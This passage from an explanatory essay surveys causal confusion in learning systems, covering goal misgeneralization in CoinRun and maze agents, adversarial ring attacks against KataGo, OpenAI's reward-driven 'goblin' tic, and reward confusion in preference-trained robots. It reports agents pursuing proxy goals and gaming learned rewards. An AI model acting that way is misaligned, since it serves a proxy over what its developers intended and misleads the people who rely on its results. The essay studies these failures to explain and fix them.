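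Most of the remedies also supply knowledge that the recordings lack. Kim and colleagues decided that viewpoint and lighting shouldn't matter, and Sun and colleagues asked people to mark what was relevant. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need people to supply this knowledge, but it works only if the model can already locate the object. It made no difference for a bottle of barbecue sauce that π0.5 couldn't reliably find by name.

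### Learning from other people's experiments

Evans's reply depends on text containing records of interventions and their results, which robot demonstrations usually lack. Scientific papers and accounts of how someone fixed a program are examples. The data in them are experimental even though the model reading them didn't carry out the experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a learner could learn a method of experimenting from such records and then use it on something new.

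One experiment used a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The recorded expert first set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. A network learned to imitate this expert by behavioral cloning alone.

In the training records, the variable D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules based on correlation, or a rule that repeated whichever earlier action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment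 only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen those five together.

Unlike the expert in Ortega's slot machine example, Lampinen's expert starts each episode knowing no more about the system than the imitator does, and learns about it through experiments that the records show in full. Its actions therefore don't depend on information missing from the records, and a network that copies the procedure gets the same information the expert had. But the network must be free to intervene in a new system, because observation alone was not enough in follow-up tests.

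Explanations helped even when the recorded data couldn't show which rule was correct. In another task, the rewarded object always differed from the rest in color, shape and texture, so the actions were consistent with three rules. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the network to predict written explanations of why the choice was right. In a later test, one object had an unusual color, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unusual shape, and the same pattern held for color and texture.

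Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of an experimenting task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model saw four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was one of two, such as color or shape, and was then tested on an episode in which a third feature mattered. It could find the right feature only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with good prompting. They expect learners that act during training to be more reliable.

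### When observations and experiments disagree

A language model usually reads experimental results alongside many ordinary correlations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested which kind of evidence a model follows when the two conflict. The test used artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables, in which a hidden common cause made X and Y move in opposite directions even though raising X raised Y. A small language model with 25.7 million parameters read a few records from a world, then had to predict Y for several values of do(X).

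Xun first gave the model observations to read and varied the share of its training examples that came from interventions, from none to all. More interventional data didn't make the model better at telling whether X raises or lowers Y, as it should have if such data taught models about cause. The share of correct directions at the six levels was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The predicted effects became larger but kept the wrong sign. Longer training didn't help either. With interventional examples only, a score for predicting the results of interventions fell from +0.20 after 2,000 training steps to −0.19 after 20,000.

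It is no surprise that observations alone failed to reveal the direction, since a hidden cause was at work. The more informative comparison varied what the model read while keeping all the training examples interventional. It covered 50 worlds:

| Records the model read | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
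| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in about four or five of the 50 worlds, because single interventions give noisy results. The model in the last row therefore avoided reversals about as well as it could. The model in the middle row had the same kind of evidence but was wrong more often than right.

That model had learned how to use the interventions. When Xun removed the observations from its input, without retraining it, its estimates went from slightly negative to 56 percent of the true effect on average. Adding interventions while keeping the observations didn't produce this improvement. In another test on 37 worlds, with the number of interventions held at four, the model got 31 directions right after reading one observation, 22 after two and 17 after four.

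In training, the model could usually rely on observed correlations. Only a few pairs of variables in each world shared a hidden cause, so the correlation had the right direction for most questions. A driver's last action is likewise a good guide except in the important cases, where it misleads.

The last row looks better than it should because X had a positive effect in every training world, so a model could do well by assuming that raising X always raises Y. Xun checked this on 27 worlds from another benchmark in which the effect was negative, and the model trained on interventions alone got 24 of them wrong. He then retrained the models with positive and negative effects in random order. The model that read only interventions recovered 74 percent of the true effect on worlds like those in its training, while the one that also read observations recovered none of it. The competition between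 the two kinds of evidence is therefore real, but a bias toward positive answers remained on the other benchmark even after retraining.

Making the model 36 times larger didn't remove the competition. When trained on mixed evidence, the larger model got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave usable answers, compared with 3 of 50 for a model of the same size trained only on interventions. The larger model's estimates were also much weaker than the small model's, perhaps because it needed more training. These artificial worlds contain none of the explanations that helped Lampinen's learners, and the largest model had under a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the leading language models. Still, it weakens the idea that adding experimental results to the training data is enough to make a model use them.

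### What has to be in the records

More data helps when it contains exceptions to the false rule and the learner can observe the true cause. If copying a driver's last action fails on one step in 20, a million steps contain 50,000 failures, and a large network can learn from them which inputs to use instead. If each task is always recorded with its own camera, even a million episodes contain no exceptions to the rule that the camera identifies the task. If the true cause is hidden, the data contain many exceptions, but the learner can't predict when they will occur, and more data only helps it estimate their frequency more exactly.

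Text is more promising than most recorded data because people have already carried out many of the necessary interventions and explained the results. It is less useful for questions nobody has investigated, such as what a particular new model's actions will cause.

A small amount of intervention can be enough to fill the gap. Xing's robot needed demonstrations with one more object. Even the game players didn't learn from passive recordings alone. Yue and colleagues let a trained policy play while a person watched, took over when it got stuck, and steered it back to a normal position. These corrections made up less than 1 percent of the recordings, but no other recordings began with the policy's own mistakes.

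## Game-playing agents that learn by trial: CoinRun and Go

Several game-playing agents have continued to act on false assumptions through millions of steps of practice, even though reinforcement learning, unlike copying recordings, exposes an agent to the results of its own mistakes from the start.

### A banker and a corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested A2C, the algorithm that avoided Ashton's barometer error, on simple games designed to mislead it. In one of them, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can hand some to a banker, who disappears and later returns with more. There are three bankers:

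| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in steps | Profit per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 6.7 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 13.3 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5.6 |

All five trained agents settled on the same routine. They invested with the Green Banker, ran to a far corner of the board, waited there for the payout and ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker's spot would have earned more. If the walk takes about 30 steps each way, the agent can invest only once every 60 steps, which halves its profit.

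Bontrager and colleagues compare this with Skinner's pigeons. They assume that each agent happened to be in the corner when an early payout arrived, and that little discouraged the habit because the money came anyway. They also noticed that the walk lasted about as long as the delay, so the agent's position indicated when the payout was due. Going to the corner may therefore have helped with credit assignment. A2C updated its estimates from five steps at a time, so the credit for a payout had to pass back through all the steps since the investment. That is probably easier when each step looks different than when the agent stands still and the screen stays the same.

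The agents also stopped investing with the best banker. Early in training they invested with all three by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid bankers, who take money at once and pay much later, and they went back only to the Green Banker. This is the hot stove effect again, since an agent that never invests with the Red Banker can't discover that he pays best. These agents could still have waited somewhere else or tried another banker, whereas in the next case no move could have exposed the error.

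### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

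This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely accompanied the rewarded goal in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

During training the agents tried an enormous variety of moves, but none could shift the coin, so reaching the end always coincided with reaching the coin. The agents had plenty of evidence about do(go right), which really did bring the reward in every training level, but none about do(put the coin in the middle), which only the designers could do. Ding's self-driving car was in the same position when it could vary its steering but not the daylight. The 100,000 levels were varied enough to teach general skill at avoiding obstacles, but the coin was at the end in all of them.

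An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, which makes the error easy to underestimate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before.

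The agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, since moving right also led to the wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was doing by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's predictions of reward depended on a different cue. The training algorithm uses two networks with shared layers. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* predicts future reward, which helps to judge the actor's choices. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. Nobody could have detected this mismatch from the training levels either.

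Langosco and colleagues trained agents on another game, in which the player needs keys to open chests and gets a reward for each chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures at the edge of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

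### How often the coin had to move

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels (2,000 in a training set of 100,000) greatly reduced the error, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

It's surprising that so few were enough, because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little. Going by Armstrong's crude program, such an agent would still get about 55 percent of the moved coins by accident. Compared with an agent that always got the coin, it would lose

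0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

or 0.9 percent of its reward.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that losses this small can leave a false goal in place. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible reward, it can stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. The same policy may do far worse after training, where such levels may be common. But the theorem only shows that this can happen, and in CoinRun, including such levels as 2 percent of the training set was usually enough to prevent it.

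Shah and colleagues at DeepMind instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The agents also collected coins in the other 80 percent, where they had never seen one.

Reliance on location was harder to train away in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, shown as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent did better in mazes with the cheese placed fully at random, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

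One likely reason for the difference is that a CoinRun agent crosses the whole level to reach the end. If it learns to go right and take any coin it meets, it will find coins anywhere in the level. A mouse that goes to the corner region and then looks for cheese will do just as well in training, but will walk away from cheese in the opposite corner. The two teams also used different training algorithms, so the comparison is not exact.

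Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest choosing the training levels by *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy could get in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. An adversary that looks for high regret will therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows it, so these rare levels become common in training. They prove that if training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, that policy's reward will be within ε of the best possible in any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. An adversary that looked only for low reward could pick levels in which no policy does well, and the mouse might learn nothing about the cheese from them.

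In experiments on small mazes, existing methods that let an adversary choose the training levels resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly drawn levels, though they did not always prevent it. Designers can use these methods without knowing which false goal the agent has learned, but the adversary must be able to move the cheese, and the reward must still be correct after the cheese moves.

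Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose the agent's goal. Their agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the end and reaching the coin. The person chose between them from one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 65.42 percent for a version that pursued both goals without the person's answer. The single human answer was clearly valuable, but the algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it arrived at such convenient candidates.

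When a reward doesn't distinguish between two possible goals, only a person can decide which is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The reward had never distinguished color from shape, so nothing in the agent's training made this choice wrong.

### When the agent changes its own situation

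An agent can also create the situation that exposes its false goal, but this may happen after training has stopped. In a grid game from Shah and colleagues, the player gains a point for each apple and loses one when caught by a monster. Shields protect the player and destroy any monster that hits them. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields almost always useful. In episodes of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps did not do this, because they had experienced the world without monsters.

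Continued learning can correct such an error after it has done damage. In a second game, the agent learned without interruption and earned points by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it lacked the skill to cut too many. Once it improved, it usually cut them all down and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, it never got the chance to apply that lesson.

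Even a clear signal of failure may not help an agent that has never needed to respond to one. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other DeepMind researchers had trained to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and following it always earned rewards. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe every penalty, but it kept following the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. In training, the partner had sometimes disappeared midway through an episode but had never been unreliable. The agent's original developers suggest training with a wider range of partners.

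### A ring of stones

An opponent in a game can create situations that the designers did not think of, but even an opponent that is also learning can fail to find a false belief worth exploiting. The board game Go provides an example. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human.

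In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary played against it and learned from the games. The adversary could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

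The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

KataGo normally examines many possible continuations before it moves, and each position it examines counts as a *visit*. At 4,096 visits per move it is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used only 600 visits:

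| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Each of the last two rows is based on 50 games. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even after a billion visits.

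The adversary loses to human amateurs. Yet KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game against the adversary, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. People have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs.

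### Why self-play missed it

KataGo pursued the right goal, winning, but misjudged how likely certain positions were to lead to a win, whereas the CoinRun agents had misidentified what brought the reward and pursued the wrong goal. Ordinary legal moves can create the positions KataGo misjudges, and playing them out exposes the error. Exposing the CoinRun agents' error required someone to move the coin, because the agents could not move it through ordinary play. Both errors lasted because training rarely or never included the situations where they hurt performance, and the agents did well everywhere else.

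Self-play can make such situations rare. If two copies of a program both evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack or defend it, so neither learns that it can be captured. In Fudenberg and Levine's game, the accusers' false belief likewise led everyone to behave in a way that never tested it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

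KataGo's developer has suggested another explanation. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule may fail for large groups. If so, the false evaluation is close to causal confusion after all, because the network relies on local features that accompany safety in ordinary groups but don't guarantee it in a ring.

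Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network caused the weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits per move, it played about as well as top humans. An adversary adapted to it still beat it with rings in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The convolutional network is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but this doesn't prove that self-play is the cause, since a different or larger network might do better.

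It may seem strange that millions of visits don't reveal a capture that an amateur can see coming. The reason is that the network also guides the search. In simplified form, the search examines the move with the highest total of its estimated value and a bonus:

bonus = p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the network gives the move before searching, N is the total number of visits and n is the number of visits to this move. Suppose the move that saves the ring has p = 0.0001 and is rated 0.1 below KataGo's top choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search will not try it until 0.0001 × √N exceeds 0.1, which takes a million visits. With p = 0.01 it would take only 100. Even then, the network has to evaluate the resulting position, and it may misjudge that too. More search does help, as the adversary's falling win rate shows, but overcoming a confident error this way takes a lot of computation.

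### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon became almost useless, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

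The share of such games later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as people online found new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues still found a ring attack that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They also found a different attack that won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. In it, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from taking a stone back. After the developer added examples of both attacks to the training, another adversary used a bigger ring to beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

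Tseng and colleagues also tried much more adversarial training, putting the 2022 network and its adversary through nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as long as it searched at least a little. The ninth and last adversary still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary was trained outside these rounds with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the nine rounds had given KataGo partial protection.

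An 18 percent share thus achieved less in Go than a 2 percent share did in CoinRun. The coin is the same object wherever it is placed, so an agent that has learned to look for it can use that rule anywhere. Rings, by contrast, vary in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. People find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defense against one carried over poorly to the next.

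Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which suggests that finding them is the harder part. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. They propose finding varied attacks faster, or training a program against a population of different opponents instead of copies of itself.

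By August 2026, KataGo's developers had released newer networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes people's games, reports that the strongest of them makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But ordinary fights were never the main problem, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to rings. No one seems to have published a test of the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

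## The goblins in ChatGPT

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models put goblins in their answers because of a causal error in the reward used to train them. The reward can't be wrong in Go, where the rules determine who has won, but no such rule exists for a chatbot's answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

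A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. Most of the goblin mentions came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average for other responses.

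The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward for following the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the reward was or how often mentioning a creature raised the reward for an individual answer.

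The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, creature mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. For example, if goblins tripled from 2 to 6 percent of Nerdy answers, they might triple from 0.03 to 0.09 percent of the others. ChatGPT gave 39 times as many of the other answers, so even that low rate could produce many mentions.

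### How rewarded answers became training data

OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

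The fourth step is behavioral cloning with a model as the expert. The new model learns to copy everything in the examples, including words unrelated to why somebody selected those examples.

A toy calculation shows how little favoritism the loop needs. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and developers keep the one with the higher score and train the next model to imitate the answers they kept. At first, 2 percent of answers mention a goblin. When only one answer in a pair does, it wins 60 percent of the time. If p is the share of answers with goblins, the share among the kept answers is

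p² + 2 × 0.6 × p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share rises from 2 to 2.4 percent after one round, and to about 11 percent after ten. Suppose the developers then correct the reward, so that an answer with a goblin wins only half the time. Replacing 0.6 with 0.5 in the formula gives p, so the share stops growing but stays at about 11 percent.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, which made goblins rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. For future training, it removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

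This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, from The Decoder, reports that when OpenAI's lead researcher asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

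OpenAI therefore told GPT-5.5 in Codex's instructions never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction covered only Codex, and an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the network. In May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) described a ChatGPT conversation about a presentation that included a "filesystem goblin" and a "spreadsheet goblin".

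*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. If a reward changed how often a model used its tools, or how confident it sounded, the change could spread in the same way and attract much less attention. The essay has no data on how often this happens, but the concern is reasonable, because even with a word to search for, OpenAI didn't find the cause until about four months after it first measured the increase.

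### Which error was the superstition?

Goblins often appear in playful writing, and the error in the reward was to count them as playfulness itself. The policy had a different error. It correctly learned that creatures earned reward under the Nerdy instructions, but then used them where they earned nothing.

The error in the reward is causal confusion rather than superstition as defined here, because a reward doesn't keep up a behavior in order to be rewarded. The policy wasn't superstitious under the Nerdy instructions either, if mentioning goblins really did raise its score there, just as a pigeon isn't superstitious when it pecks a key connected to a feeder.

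The word "superstitious" fits the policy's behavior in other conversations, where it kept mentioning goblins because doing so had earned rewards elsewhere. Unlike the rituals in Skinner's account, this habit didn't start with a coincidence. Mentioning goblins really did lead to reward in some conversations, but the policy failed to learn which ones. The word fits GPT-5.5 less well, to the extent that the model was accurately imitating the goblins in its fine-tuning examples.

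This verdict depends on whether goblins themselves raised the score. OpenAI compared answers that the model happened to write, and those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. If only those other features raised the score, mentioning goblins was superstitious even under the Nerdy instructions. Researchers could settle this with an intervention, replacing the goblin in each answer with an equally playful image that has no creature in it and then scoring both versions. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test.

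### Rewards learned from preferences

The post also doesn't say how OpenAI produced the Nerdy reward. If it came from a reward model trained on people's choices, the standard training method would have left room for this mistake. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to predict which of two answers people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

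If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Suppose every playful answer in the data mentions a goblin and no dull answer does. A reward model that gives one point for playfulness and another that gives one point for goblins will make identical predictions for these answers. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion at this stage *reward confusion*.

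Tien and colleagues measured the damage it can do in three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a patient, and scratching an itch. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. A program made each choice using the true reward, so the choices contained no human error. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

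| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing policy had learned to fold up the arm and spin it, because joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the comparisons.

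The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose a position 10 centimeters in front of the mouth counts as +10 and one 10 centimeters behind it as −10. As long as the spoon stays in front, a smaller number means it is closer to the mouth. The reward model learned that smaller was better, so it gave −10 a higher reward than 0, the position of the mouth.

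Hiding irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results in Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position was relevant and the reward model misused it. Reward models also need information that policies can do without. A policy trained on the true reward fed the patient in 99.0 percent of trials even when it couldn't observe some features the reward depended on, including the food. When Tien and colleagues hid the same features from the reward model, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent.

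A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to how well the resulting policy would perform. Some reward models that were 99.5 percent accurate produced worse policies than others that were 98.5 percent accurate. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from situations in the training data, but this made its performance worse. The experiments used small networks and simulated robots, so the success rates don't carry over to chatbots.

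### Changing one feature at a time

Several newer methods try to separate the features that make an answer good from those that only accompany good answers. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these methods into those that weaken the influence of incidental features and those that strengthen the influence of causal ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind that trains a reward model to respond to the qualities that matter in an answer and ignore incidental ones. A language model first lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other training examples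 pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Because neither answer is useful for that question, the reward model learns to ignore differences in length or style between them, without anyone having to list such features in advance.

On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, Crome raised the accuracy of one reward model from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 77.5 to 87.1 percent, while on ordinary chat it fell from 97.9 to 97.5. On the hardest chat comparisons, Crome did worse than an earlier method in three of six setups. On a benchmark of reworded questions and answers that keep their original meaning, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was still 19.8 percent lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5 percent for the earlier method. Crome therefore makes reward models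 noticeably better, but they are still affected by many things that shouldn't matter.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and uses only the causal part to determine the score. Training also removes information about the reward from the other part, much as Wen's remedy for copycat policies removed information about the previous action. The reward model became more accurate and much less sensitive to length and flattery.

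Crome's ties might not have helped with the Nerdy reward. The goal of that reward was playfulness, whatever the question, so labeling a playful answer and a dull one as a tie would have taught the reward model to ignore playfulness as well as goblins. Crome would have needed pairs of equally playful answers where only one mentioned a goblin, and someone would have had to think of making them.

### Oks's comparison with human cultures

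In *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* (2026), the writer David Oks argues that habits like this come with any learning from coarse feedback. He begins with farmers in ancient Mesoamerica. People who live mainly on maize without preparing it properly develop a fatal disease called pellagra. Soaking the maize in water and ash prevents this, but the disease takes so long to appear that nobody could see which part of the preparation mattered. People therefore copied everything that successful cooks did, including blowing on the maize before putting it in the pot. Oks takes this account of *overimitation* from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

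Oks compares a language model's first stage of training to biological evolution, because it provides trillions of small corrections to individual words. He compares the later stages to culture. They provide far less feedback, which he says applies to whole answers. A model that can't tell which feature of an answer earned the reward should reproduce all of the answer's features, so Oks calls strange habits "inevitable".

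The goblins are a poor example of this. By OpenAI's account, the reward favored creature metaphors, so the model learned a behavior that did earn reward. Oks's explanation would fit better if the goblins had merely accompanied other playful features that were rewarded. He also says that human raters gave the high scores, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention human raters.

Coarse feedback makes learning slower and noisier, but a lasting error usually requires features that keep occurring together or a reward that is itself wrong. If every household both soaks the maize and blows on it, experience can't separate their effects. Once some households skip the blowing, their health will eventually show that it doesn't matter, even if the disease develops slowly. Language models often write many answers to the same prompt during reinforcement learning, so their training contains the variation that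 the village lacked.

Coarse feedback isn't necessary for such habits either. Oks borrows the term "chunky post-training" from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which traced several habits of the open model Tülu 3 to its supervised fine-tuning data. Contrary to Oks's description, supervised fine-tuning corrects a model word by word, as the first stage does. Yet Tülu 3 often responds to formal language with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85 percent of those uses in a single coding dataset.

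Murray and colleagues also directly tested what caused one habit. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these rejections, or with added examples that confirmed true claims, rejected true claims less often and still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones.

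The best evidence for Oks's view is a small experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026). Zhong had a small language model score each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used that score as the reward. Sixty training runs began with the same model and the same prompts, but each produced a model that behaved differently. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, while another wrote hyphenated nonsense. This shows that chance can shape a model when the reward is a single score per answer. But this reward had no definite goal, so the experiment doesn't show how much chance matters when a model is trained to learn something specific.

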